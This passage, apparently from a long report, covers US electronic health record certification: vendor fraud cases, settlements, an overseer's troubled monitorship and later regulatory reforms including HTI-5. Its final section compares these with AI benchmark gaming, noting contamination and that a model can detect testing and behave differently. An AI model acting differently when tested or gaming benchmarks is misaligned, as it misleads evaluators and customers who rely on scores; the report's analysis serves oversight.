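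Spokane had other problems too. In a separate inspection, VA OIG found that transferring data from the old system had left inaccurate medication lists, and that the new software wrongly discontinued some drugs. On 3 March 2022, a routine software upgrade caused an outage that jumbled patients' data, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Complaints about the new EHR have continued. Primary care staff said tasks took three to four times longer than in the old system (VA OIG, 2025). That is their own estimate, and they were comparing the new software with a system they knew well.

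### Faults of the product and faults of the installation

A certification test shows that a function can work in favourable conditions. The software is usually operated by the vendor's staff, who know which menu to open and have rehearsed the script. An expert demonstrating Cerner's order screen would naturally have picked a matched location, but a doctor in Spokane, given a list of every location in the hospital, could not tell which ones would work. A demonstration with a few fictional patients also cannot show how software will handle a busy hospital's orders or an upgrade while people are using it.

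The usability tests had similar gaps. The review *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites an evaluation that concluded certification was not designed to prevent patient harm. The required tests did not use a representative sample of users or real clinical scenarios, or simulate the changes that hospitals make to the software.

Better certification tests could have caught some of these faults but not others:

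| Fault | Where it arose | Could a test of the factory version catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin code next to the word "codeine" | Product | Yes, by checking the codes |
| Decimal point missing from a dose | Probably the product | Yes, by trying varied doses |
| Orders lost in the unknown queue | Product design and incomplete matching of locations | Partly, by choosing an invalid location |
| Drug warnings switched off | Installation | No |
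| No warning about a drug that harms a fetus, because the record does not show the pregnancy | The hospital's record-keeping | No |

The unknown queue is the hardest failure to classify. It looks like an installation fault because the locations were specific to Spokane, but Cerner was responsible for matching them, and a safer design would have rejected an undeliverable order at any hospital. A tester who deliberately entered a bad location would probably have noticed the problem. Amit Trivedi of ICSA Labs had called for this kind of negative testing in 2014.

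Vendors are also partly responsible for installation faults, because they decide what a hospital can change and how easily it can switch off a safety check by accident. Medicare told hospitals to assess the safety of their own EHRs but did not require them to fix the problems they found. Experts quoted by MDedge said developers should share the work of assessment.

Another approach is to certify how a hospital uses its software as well as the software itself. *Development and Content Validation of a Self-Assessment Checklist* describes a checklist that researchers in South Korea developed for this purpose. They argue that a product's technical conformance is not enough to make its use safe. But a checklist that hospitals fill in themselves is a form of attestation, so it would need outside checks to be good evidence of safe use.

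### A minimum standard

Defenders of certification can fairly say that it promised only to get doctors and hospitals off paper and onto software with certain basic functions. Nearly every hospital now has a certified EHR, and hospitals used the functions too. Those in the study of meaningful use thresholds entered an average of 85% of their medication orders by computer, which is necessary for software to check an order automatically.

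Certification also made records more uniform. Before the program, practices and hospitals with EHRs could rarely send a structured patient summary to anyone outside. By 2013, D'Amore and colleagues could read all 91 of their sample documents with one free program. The documents had many faults, but their common format made the faults much easier to find and fix.

It is hard to tell how much of this certification caused, because the payments began at the same time and were probably the main reason for adoption. Certification probably contributed more to the common format, which vendors had to produce to pass, than to the improvement in drug safety scores. Co and colleagues attribute that improvement to hospitals and vendors responding to their Leapfrog results, and they cite earlier research in which hospitals that took the test repeatedly did better in later years.

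The defence works best for problems that certification was never meant to address, such as a hospital switching off a warning. It does not excuse the vendors that got certificates without naming a design process, or the 358 products that did not conform in use, because they did not meet even the minimum.

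## How were false certificates discovered, and what did they cost?

People who worked with the software brought four of the five main cases, and the government brought the fifth. As far as the public record shows, no testing laboratory, certification body or routine surveillance check started any of them. The vendors paid between $500,000 and $155 million, usually years after they got their certificates. Most of these payments also covered alleged kickbacks.

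### Who noticed

Brendan Delaney found the faults in eClinicalWorks' software while installing it as a technician for New York City's Division of Health Care Access and Improvement. He sued in Vermont on 1 May 2015, the same month the certification body retested the product's drug codes and passed it again.

Leighsa Wilson had operated the computer during Viztek's test. Amanda Long, a vice president at Modernizing Medicine, left in July 2017 and sued the company ten weeks later. Toby Markowitz and Elizabeth Ringold, who sued NextGen, were clinicians who used its software in South Carolina's prisons. Greenway's case had no whistleblower. It is unclear what first drew prosecutors to the company, but the Vermont office that brought the case had settled with eClinicalWorks less than two years earlier.

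Wilson could describe the alleged cheating because she took part in it. Delaney and the two prison clinicians were outside the companies, so they mostly saw software that did not work. Delaney's complaint listed defects such as unreliable tracking of medications and laboratory results, according to *Permenter et al v. eClinical Works LLC* (2022), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in a later case against the company. The sixteen typed-in drug codes appear in the government's complaint two years later. The government's complaint against NextGen quotes internal messages that a prison clinician is unlikely to have seen. Probably the users gave investigators a reason to look, and the investigators then found evidence of the alleged cheating by using their power to demand documents.

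A certification body has no such power. The one that certified eClinicalWorks found in 2015 that the product broke the data export rule, but a fault like that looks the same whether the vendor lied or made a mistake. A certifier also earns nothing by exposing a client, while a successful whistleblower gets a share of the money recovered. Delaney received about $30 million, or 19% of the settlement, and Markowitz and Ringold received $5.58 million, or 18% of theirs.

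### How a vendor's lie became a doctor's false claim

EHR vendors did not claim the incentive payments themselves, because Medicare and Medicaid paid the doctors. But the False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to make a false claim, and prosecutors relied on that. Their argument had four steps:

1. The vendor falsely tells the certification body that its product meets the criteria.
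2. The certification body believes it and issues a certificate.
3. A doctor buys the product and attests to the government that the practice uses properly certified technology.
4. The government makes a payment for which the doctor did not really qualify.

The doctor has made a false claim without knowing it, so the vendor is liable and the doctor is not. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in 1943, in a case about contractors who rigged bids for public works.

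According to the Justice Department's complaint against Modernizing Medicine, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. A vendor that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The loss is what the government paid doctors, which can be far more than the vendor earned from selling them the software.

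### What the vendors paid

| Vendor | Certified | Sued | Settled | Sum | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | July 2013 | May 2015 | May 2017 | $155 million | About $30 million |
| Greenway | Under the 2014 Edition | 2019, by the government | February 2019 | $57.25 million | None |
| Viztek | March 2016 | December 2017 | August 2020 | $500,000 | Entitled to a share |
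| Modernizing Medicine | After a test in early 2014 | September 2017 | November 2022 | $45 million | Entitled to a share |
| NextGen | Early 2013 | 2018 | July 2023 | $31 million | $5.58 million |

The five settlements total $288.75 million, but that figure covers more than false certification. Only Viztek's settlement was about certification alone. The other four also resolved allegations that the vendor had paid customers to recommend its product. The Justice Department alleged that NextGen gave customers credits, often worth as much as $10,000, when their recommendations led to sales, and also handed out tickets to sporting events. Modernizing Medicine's case was mostly about kickbacks. The announcements do not divide the sums between the two kinds of allegation.

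The alleged kickbacks probably made the certification problem worse. A doctor who doubted the certificate might have asked a colleague who used the product, and the vendor might have been paying that colleague.

Individuals were also held responsible. Three founders of eClinicalWorks were liable along with the company for $154.92 million. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. In the Viztek case, Konica Minolta paid because it had bought the company partway through testing.

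The cases took years to settle. NextGen settled about ten years after it got its certificate and nearly seven years after Medicare's bonus payments ended. Even the fastest whistleblower case, against eClinicalWorks, settled nearly four years after the company got its certificate.

### An overseer for eClinicalWorks

As part of its settlement, eClinicalWorks signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement with the health department's Office of Inspector General. In these agreements, which are common in health care fraud cases, a company accepts outside supervision, and in return the office agrees not to seek the company's exclusion from Medicare and other federal health programs.

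This agreement was unusual because it covered software. eClinicalWorks had to hire an independent organisation to oversee its software quality and report to the government every six months. The company also had to warn customers promptly about safety problems and list them publicly on its customer website. Customers could get updated versions or have the company transfer their data to another vendor, both free of charge. The transfer option was valuable because the software had allegedly lacked the required function for exporting patients' data in bulk. Greenway agreed to similar terms in 2019.

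The best account of how this supervision worked is a June 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, a second whistleblower case. Judge Marc Treadwell was deciding whether the case could go to trial, so he had to view the evidence as favourably as possible to the whistleblowers. But much of what he described comes from the overseer's own reports.

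The overseer, Quandary Peak Research, delivered its first assessment on 12 December 2017. It could not confirm that the software met all the certification criteria. The company's certification-testing team appeared to be "tasked with passing the certification-testing process and little else." Sixteen days later, the company's new product, Version 11, received its certificate.

Relations then got steadily worse:

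- In July 2018 the Inspector General demanded a penalty because the company had not reported patient safety risks within 48 hours. The company paid $132,500.
- In October 2019 the Inspector General demanded another $2,717,500, mainly for ignoring or delaying the overseer's recommendations. The company negotiated its way out of paying by accepting extra obligations, including a patient safety board.
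- In July 2020 the overseer wrote that it was concerned the software was unsafe and was unlikely to become reasonably safe before the agreement ended.
- In January 2021 it reported that the company had repeatedly given it inaccurate information. It had relied on the company's figures to report that one problem persisted for 1.6% of customers. The true figure was about 93%.
- In February 2021 it told the Inspector General that security staff had supplied falsified reports for three months of the previous year.

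eClinicalWorks asked the Inspector General to dismiss Quandary Peak, alleging that some of its team had shown "ethnic bias". Quandary Peak denied this, and the Inspector General refused. The company then pursued the overseer directly. They reached a confidential settlement under which Quandary Peak replaced key members of the team, including its leader, and promised not to tell the government about the settlement unless asked. The new leader later testified that he had no training in software security.

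According to the whistleblowers, the remaining reports were far less critical. That could partly reflect real improvements, since the company had been fixing some of the faults. The episode suggests that an overseer can come under much the same pressure as a testing laboratory if the company it is checking hires it and supplies its information. The Inspector General had approved Quandary Peak and received its reports, but the company was still able to change who wrote them.

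### The certificates and the customers

A settlement did not end a vendor's certification. Greenway's chief executive said in 2019 that all its products were still certified, and eClinicalWorks got the Version 11 certificate seven months after paying $155 million. The announcements of the Viztek and NextGen settlements do not mention either vendor losing a certificate.

ONC opened a review of version 11's electronic prescribing in December 2020, and eClinicalWorks withdrew the product from the program in June 2022 to resolve the matter. An earlier version had allegedly passed testing for the same function with sixteen typed-in codes.

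Doctors generally kept their incentive payments, and the government recovered its money only from the vendors. CMS told eClinicalWorks' customers in 2017 that it did not plan to audit them over the software's flaws. This was fair, because they had relied on a federal certificate. But many had to keep using faulty software or go through the trouble of replacing it.

### The second case against eClinicalWorks

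Alex Permenter, Eric Rodighiero and Chris Wheeler run an IT company in Macon, Georgia, that supports medical practices, many of which use eClinicalWorks. They said that while fixing customers' systems in 2018, they found that an outsider could read and change patients' records without a password. They sued eClinicalWorks that October. The government investigated for three years and declined to join the case, so the three continued it alone.

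They accused eClinicalWorks of falsely attesting that Version 11 met the security criteria, not of rigging a test. The difference matters because, under the 2015 Edition, ONC had stopped testing some criteria and accepted the vendor's word for them.

eClinicalWorks argued that its software had passed the required tests in April 2021. Treadwell replied that the certificate dated from December 2017, so the later test did not settle whether the original attestation was true. More importantly, he held that a vendor promises to meet the criteria whether or not anyone tests them. On this view, passing the test script is no defence if the vendor knows the product falls short elsewhere.

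The company also argued that the dispute was only a difference of opinion. Treadwell disagreed because ONC's criteria are precise enough for an expert to check. One criterion requires software either to encrypt patient data left on a user's computer or to leave none there. eClinicalWorks admitted that it had designed its software to store some test results on users' computers without encryption. It had called this a temporary fix, but it lasted from 2010 to 2021. Treadwell held that a reasonable jury could find the attestations false. The overseer's reports also made it hard for the company to argue that its compliance efforts ruled out knowing misconduct.

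The company's best argument was probably that the government had learned of the alleged flaws but had neither revoked the certificate nor stopped paying doctors. Treadwell did not think this was decisive. The government had repeatedly pressed the company to fix the flaws, and the Justice Department said CMS was arguably obliged to pay doctors as long as the software remained certified.

To estimate damages, the whistleblowers' expert recalculated doctors' Medicare scores as if they had earned no points for using certified technology, then worked out how much less Medicare would have paid. One estimate reached $388 million. The company objected that even uncertified software has some value. Treadwell answered that the government had paid for the use of properly certified technology, not for software, and that the whistleblowers could try to recover those payments.

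He rejected a second, much larger theory that the security flaws made every Medicare claim by every customer false because doctors had promised to comply with federal privacy law. The vendor had never attested to compliance with that law, and compliance depends on how each practice is run.

The court decided only that a jury could hear the certification claim, not that eClinicalWorks had committed fraud. The company denied the allegations, and the parties settled on confidential terms partway through the trial, at the end of July 2026. As a result, there is no verdict on whether the Version 11 certificate was false.

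The case also showed how hard it can be to get evidence out of a vendor, even with a court's help. Consultants hired by the company to test the whistleblowers' allegations confirmed some of them. The company's lawyers then hid much of that work and lied about how far its expert witness had relied on it. In his fourth sanctions ruling in the case, Judge Treadwell called this a "widespread, long-running cover-up" (*Permenter v. eClinicalWorks, LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, 2026). In September 2026 he ordered the lawyers' two firms to pay $2 million (Manins, 2026, *Law firms fined $2M over 'widespread, long-running cover-up' in Georgia case*). The whistleblowers' lawyer told Manins that they had spent two years fighting for information they should have been given.

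### Did cheating pay?

A vendor that cared only about money would cheat if its gain *G* was larger than the chance *p* of being caught times the penalty *F*, so the break-even chance is *G*/*F*. Suppose a false certificate is worth $100 million to a vendor (an assumed figure, not an estimate of what eClinicalWorks earned). With a penalty of $155 million, the break-even chance is 100/155, or about 65%. A vendor that thinks its chance of being caught is lower than that would expect to profit from cheating.

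| Penalty | Where the figure comes from | Break-even chance for a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $31 million | NextGen's settlement | None: cheating pays even if the vendor is sure to be caught |
| $155 million | eClinicalWorks' settlement | 65% |
| $319 million | Three times the $106.2 million the Permenter whistleblowers believed they could prove by 2026 | 31% |
| $1.16 billion | Three times the earlier $388 million estimate | 9% |

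The law's full penalties would deter vendors much better than the settlements did, but vendors have little reason to expect them. In the sanctions ruling, Treadwell considered entering judgment against eClinicalWorks without a trial. He decided against it partly because the damages were so large, and wrote that he would not have hesitated in a $1 million case.

Delay weakens deterrence further. If a vendor discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $155 million penalty four years away is worth about $106 million today, and the break-even chance rises to 94%.

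On the other hand, $100 million may be much too high an estimate of the gain from cheating. An honest vendor could often have finished the missing functions and sold the software later. NextGen would have had to wait more than two months for a working version. If cheating gained a vendor only $20 million over doing the work properly, it would break even at a 13% chance of a $155 million penalty. The calculation also leaves out legal fees, lost customers and five years of supervision.

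Viztek's president allegedly said the company could lose millions of dollars if certification was late. If that was right, a $500,000 settlement could not have deterred Viztek even if detection had been certain.

Rewards for whistleblowers help because they make cheating more likely to be caught. Rigging a test usually takes several people. If ten employees know about it and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real chance could be much lower, because colleagues who share a boss and fear for their jobs may all stay silent.

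This protection also depends on the courts. eClinicalWorks argued that private whistleblower suits are unconstitutional. Treadwell rejected the argument, and the federal appeals court covering Georgia has since upheld such suits, but the challenges will probably continue, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests*.

### How common was cheating?

Five cases are too few to show how common cheating was, and they are not a random sample. A case reached the public only if someone noticed a problem, found a lawyer and sued, or if prosecutors happened to look. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence that cheating was rare, even though the federal list already had 3,590 certified products by August 2013. Four of the five cases went through a single US attorney's office, in Vermont. It seems unlikely that the other offices had no such cases to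 bring, so most of them were probably not looking. Whistleblower suits also begin in secret, and Permenter's stayed sealed for three years, so there may be cases that nobody outside the government knows about.

The settlements could also overstate the problem, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of triple damages.

Five cases would imply about ten cheating vendors if each had a 50% chance of being caught, and about a hundred if the chance was 5%. We can't tell from the settlements which is closer, because they cover only the vendors that were caught. To find out, ONC would have had to re-examine a random sample of certified products, using new test data and the versions customers had installed.

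## What did regulators change, and did it work?

ONC briefly required something close to that check. In October 2015 it told certification bodies to examine a random selection of certified products each year where customers were using them, but it stopped enforcing the requirement less than two years later. ONC also introduced real world testing and AI "model cards" to address real gaps, then cut both back before anyone had shown how well they worked.

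The latest cuts come from a rule called HTI-5, which ONC finalised in October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December.

| Reform | Failure it addressed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Field surveillance, 2015 | Certifiers rarely looked at installed products | ONC stopped enforcing the random checks in 2017 |
| Direct review by ONC, 2016 | ONC had no clear way to remove a bad product | ONC used it on eClinicalWorks' Version 11 |
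| Self-declaration, 2017 | Testing cost time and money | HTI-5 extends it to usability |
| Ban on gag clauses, 2020 | Customers could not warn each other about faults | Not among the conditions HTI-5 changes |
| Real world testing, from 2021 | Software that passed a test might not work for customers | HTI-5 ends the annual plans and narrows the results |
| Automated test tools | A vendor could fool a person watching a screen | ONC plans to rely on them more |
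| AI model cards, from 2025 | Buyers knew little about how AI tools were built | HTI-5 removes them |

### Random checks in the field

In its October 2015 rule, ONC told certification bodies to check whether certified functions worked in the clinics and hospitals that had installed them. ONC intended these checks to be more informative than the eClinicalWorks retest, which had reused the same sixteen drugs.

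If a product failed, the vendor had to propose a plan to correct it, and the certification body had to publish the fault on the federal product list. A vendor that did not fix the problem could lose its certificate.

ONC had proposed that each certification body randomly check 10% of its products a year, but the final rule required only 2%. At that rate, a product's chance of being selected over five years was slightly under 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). This was too low to deter much cheating by itself, because in the earlier calculation a vendor with only $20 million to gain broke even at 13%.

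Random checks were more useful for measuring how common faults were. Six of the roughly 44 random checks by mid-2019 found nonconformities. If the checked products were a fair sample, the true share of faulty products was probably between 6% and 27%. This range is wide, but it is the best available estimate for certified products overall. A few more years of checks would have narrowed it.

In September 2017, four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, ONC announced that it would not act against certification bodies that skipped the random checks. It wanted them to concentrate on complaints and on certifying products to the 2015 Edition. In 2020 it made random checks optional.

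ONC had a reasonable argument, because checks that followed complaints were almost four times as likely as random checks to find a nonconformity. But random checks could have found faults that nobody notices, such as a drug interaction check that silently fails to run, if the inspector tried the right cases.

Surveillance found nonconformities in 358 products. This is good evidence that checking after certification was worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether products improved over time.

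### Power over products and laboratories

In October 2016, ONC closed the gap the Inspector General had pointed out. A new rule let it review and remove a certified product directly, even if the tester had done nothing wrong. ONC could step in when a product might pose a serious risk to public health or safety, or when a certification body could not deal with the problem.

ONC could now order a correction, suspend a certificate or terminate it. It could also ban a vendor from certifying anything else until the vendor had fixed the problem for affected customers. The same rule gave ONC direct authority over testing laboratories, which had previously needed only accreditation. A laboratory that ignored signs of cheating could lose its authorisation even if its accreditor was satisfied.

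The review of eClinicalWorks' Version 11 shows the value and limits of this power. Under the earlier rules, ONC might have struggled to get the product withdrawn without showing that the tester had done something wrong. But the review took eighteen months, during which customers could still use Version 11 to qualify for payments.

Products could also lose their certificates before this reform. In April 2013 the health department announced that two products from a small vendor, EHRMagic, had lost theirs after failing a retest. The larger vendors accused of fraud seem to have fared better. eClinicalWorks, for example, was evidently not under a ban when it got the Version 11 certificate soon after its settlement.

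A count of withdrawn certificates would be hard to interpret because it would mix routine withdrawals with those linked to enforcement. Vendors withdraw products for ordinary reasons, such as replacing them or the expiry of an old edition, but a vendor may also withdraw a product to end an investigation, as eClinicalWorks did.

### Letting vendors declare

In September 2017, ONC also let vendors self-declare that they met 30 of the 2015 Edition's 55 criteria, by its count at the time. Vendors no longer had to demonstrate those functions to a laboratory.

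Regulators replaced some tests with self-declaration to save time and money, and to let laboratories concentrate on how well products exchanged data. The change did nothing to prevent cheating. How much it weakened the program depends on how effective the old tests were. Dropping a test as easy to rig as the preferred-language test removes little protection against fraud.

Self-declaration weakens protection against honest mistakes more than protection against deliberate deception. A vendor that has misread a criterion may sincerely declare that its product complies, even though a short demonstration might have shown that it did not. Self-declaration also removes the tester, who might notice something outside the script, as Viztek's tester allegedly did.

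Whistleblowers can still sue over a false declaration, as they did over Version 11. But someone has to discover that the declaration is false, and self-declaration removes one chance to find out.

### The Cures Act conditions

At the end of 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which set conditions on the conduct of any company that wanted to keep its products certified. ONC published the detailed rules on 1 May 2020, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed version of HTI-5.

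One condition banned gag clauses, which some vendors had used to stop customers from discussing a product's faults or sharing screenshots of them. A vendor could no longer restrict what people said about its software's usability, security or ability to exchange data, or about their experience of using it. Vendors could still protect some trade secrets and unreleased features, but they could not block reports of safety problems to the government.

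Banning gag clauses was a sensible response, because people who worked with the software had brought most of the main fraud cases. The ban makes it easier for warnings like those on the Cerner user forum to spread, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for faults or a reward for reporting them. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody counted the warnings that the old contracts had suppressed.

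Another condition required vendors, starting in April 2022, to attest twice a year that they were complying with the rules. These attestations are weak evidence of compliance, because the vendors in the fraud cases had allegedly already signed false ones. The main benefit is probably legal, since an executive who has to sign every six months will find it harder to claim later that nobody at the company was paying attention.

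### Real world testing

The Cures Act also required vendors to test their certified products in the kinds of places where customers used them. Each year, a vendor wrote a plan for what it would measure, where and how, carried it out over the following year, and then published the results. The first plans came out in late 2021 and the first results in early 2023.

In principle, testing the software at a customer's site addressed one of the worst weaknesses of the original tests, because it should show what the released version can do.

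The weakness was that vendors designed the tests themselves. Suppose a vendor in eClinicalWorks' position had to test electronic prescribing. Measuring the share of prescriptions that carried an RxNorm code would have exposed the problem, because the result would have been close to zero. Although both would be real measurements from real clinics, a vendor with something to hide would instead measure the share of prescriptions that reached the pharmacy, which could have been nearly 100%.

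Vendors could also choose which customers took part, and vendors that used different measures were hard to compare. The testing would have been much harder to game if all vendors had used the same measures for each criterion, at sites someone else had picked. Real world testing was still an improvement on a rehearsed demonstration, because a vendor would at least have had to use its product outside its own offices.

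### From watched demonstrations to automated tools

Viztek allegedly fooled its tester by switching to a browser tab with a prepared screen. That trick would not work on a program that reads the product's data directly, and ONC has gradually moved more of its testing to such programs.

One example is Cypress, which tests whether an EHR can calculate measures of the quality of care. It gives the product records for a set of fictional patients and compares the product's results with the correct ones. In June 2017 ONC approved an alternative from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private organisation. ONC's *A First Step to Diversify the Certification Program's Testing Portfolio* (2017) called it the first test method from industry that the program had accepted, and said one set of test results could now serve several purposes. NCQA also planned to apply to become a testing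 laboratory, which would have let it run tests it had designed itself, much as CCHIT did before the federal program.

Another tool, Inferno, tests application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Since the end of 2022, vendors with the relevant certificates have had to offer customers an API based on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard for exchanging health data in small pieces, such as a single prescription. Inferno sends requests to the product and checks whether the replies follow the standard.

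Automated tools can run far more cases than a person can, and they apply the same rules to every vendor, so fixed scripts are mostly unnecessary for consistency. But Inferno's code is public, and vendors load the test patients into their own systems beforehand. A vendor could still connect the tool to a build made just for the test. The tool also has to check the right thing. The older NIST validator was automated, but it passed documents whether or not their drug codes were valid.

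### Did cheating become less common?

The public record does not show whether the reforms worked. The vendors in the five main fraud cases all got their disputed certificates between 2013 and March 2016, before most of these reforms began. The lack of later certificates among these cases could mean that the reforms worked or that newer cases have not yet surfaced. A vendor that cheated in 2019 would not settle until 2029 if the process took ten years, as it did for NextGen.

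Self-declaration further complicates the comparison. It removes tests that vendors could have rigged, so the number of rigged tests could fall even if just as many certificates were false.

The settlements may also have frightened other vendors into behaving better, in which case ONC's reforms would deserve only part of the credit. Continued random checks would have helped answer this question by letting ONC compare failure rates from year to year.

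### Model cards for AI tools

By the early 2020s, many EHRs included predictive tools, such as alerts that a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A hospital could buy such a tool without knowing which patients' data the developer had used to build it, or whether anyone had tested it on patients like its own.

ONC tried to fix this with a rule called HTI-1. It took effect in March 2024 and required compliance from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*. If certified software came with a predictive tool, the developer had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which ONC called source attributes. People usually called the result a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that the attributes included:

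- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- the data it had learned from
- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed
- its known risks, and the plan for monitoring it.

Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. However, ONC set no minimum level of accuracy. A developer could comply by honestly describing a mediocre sepsis alert on its card, and it was up to the hospital to read the card and decide whether to use the tool.

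HTI-5 removes all of these requirements. Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them current or undergo certification audits of how they monitor a model for drift (gradual change in its performance). The model card requirement will have lasted just under two years.

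### What HTI-5 changed in the end

Much of the commentary on HTI-5 describes the December 2025 proposal, which was far more sweeping than the final rule. ONC had planned to remove more than half of its 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026) wrote in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* that ONC had significantly scaled back its approach.

| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
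|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left alone | 19 | 39 |
| Privacy and security criteria | Remove all 13 | Keep |
| Safety-enhanced design | Remove | Keep, but vendors attest |
| Real world testing | Cut back plans and results | No annual plans; results for certain APIs only |
| AI model cards | Remove | Remove |
| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

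The safety-enhanced design criterion required the usability tests and reports that Ratwani's team examined. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had listed it for removal. The criterion survives, but according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, vendors will now attest to it instead of running formal usability tests. Many vendors filed incomplete reports even when the tests were compulsory. Attestation seems unlikely to make them more careful, and it may leave outside researchers with no test results to examine.

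ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposal, said that ONC wanted to reduce the requirements for both real world testing plans and results. According to Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, the final rule ends the annual plans and has vendors report results only for the core API criteria and for APIs that doctors use to ask insurers to approve a treatment. Gayed relies on Pennic's report for both points, so the two accounts are not independent. Real world testing would presumably no longer cover electronic prescribing, the function that eClinicalWorks allegedly faked.

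Thirteen of the 21 removals and revisions take effect on 28 December 2026, seven on 1 January 2027 and one in 2030.

### The case for cutting

ONC argues that it is removing requirements that cost a lot and achieved little. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says that developers will have more time for what their customers need and that lower barriers to certification will increase competition. It also wants to rebuild the program around FHIR-based APIs and drop older criteria that only require a product to have a given function.

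This fits Halamka's earlier advice to test fewer things and focus on data exchange. APIs are also easier to test automatically than most other functions, so a smaller program could be more rigorous.

The $1.55 billion in savings is less dramatic than it sounds because it is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). Strangely, the total barely changed when ONC decided to remove 14 criteria instead of 34. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) put the proposal's savings at $1.53 billion. Either the 20 criteria that ONC kept cost very little to meet, or ONC calculated the two totals differently.

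ONC said that clinicians rarely opened model cards while treating patients, that the burden discouraged investment, and that it had not seen benefits to justify the cost. It also thought the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. Low use by clinicians is a fair point against a screen designed for them. The lack of demonstrated benefit is weaker evidence, because the requirement had been in force for less than two years, which is little time to find out whether hospitals were choosing better tools.

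The vendors' trade association, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the final rule. It was also pleased that ONC had dropped some proposals the association had opposed, so the industry did not want everything ONC had offered.

### The case against

Critics say the checking still has to be done and will now fall to hospitals. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* points out that removing a criterion does not make the capability unimportant. Drummond makes money from testing, but the point is correct. If a hospital needs a function that ONC no longer certifies, it has to test the function itself or trust the vendor.

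ONC accepted this argument for the privacy and security criteria, which most commenters opposed removing. According to Gayed, providers worried that they would have to verify the features themselves and that developers might drop them to save money. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

A large majority of commenters also opposed removing the model cards, but in that case ONC went ahead. Gayed defends the difference by arguing that the government should certify security features that buyers cannot easily verify, while the market can settle how a vendor explains its AI. This is not very convincing, because a hospital can't easily verify what data a model was trained on, either. If anything, it is easier to check whether software requires a second password than whether a sepsis alert was validated on suitable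 patients.

Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside but says clinicians were never the main readers. The cards were more useful to the hospital staff who choose AI tools and monitor their safety, because they could compare a vendor's claims with how the tool later performed. Hospitals can still demand the same 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so. That may work for a large hospital system, but a small clinic will probably have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

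Other regulators will not fill the whole gap. Many of the decision tools inside EHRs fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. Mondaq's legal commentary *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* described the model card requirement as narrow, but also as one of the few federal transparency rules for AI in health care.

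Nonalgorithmic also contrasts HTI-5 with a Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit showed that CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

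The AI may not have been wrong that often, since the system may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. But the figures came from records of the AI in use, and no model card would have included them. The pilot therefore supports the field checks that ONC gave up in 2017 more than the disclosures it is removing now.

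## How are tests of AI models already gamed?

Memorised answers, special test versions and repeated attempts all have close equivalents in AI testing, although some of this gaming is accidental. A model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that EHR testers did not face.

Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. A high rank brings in customers and press coverage, though it does not unlock a government payment as an EHR certificate did.

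### Questions in the training data

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model may repeat answers it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. The effect is the same as that of eClinicalWorks' sixteen typed-in drug codes, but a developer can cause it just by failing to filter the data.

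*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models wrote out other test questions in full, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021 and copies are all over the web, so ERNIE's result does not prove that anyone added the benchmark to its training data on purpose. But DeepSeek's much lower figure suggests that developers can keep most of it out.

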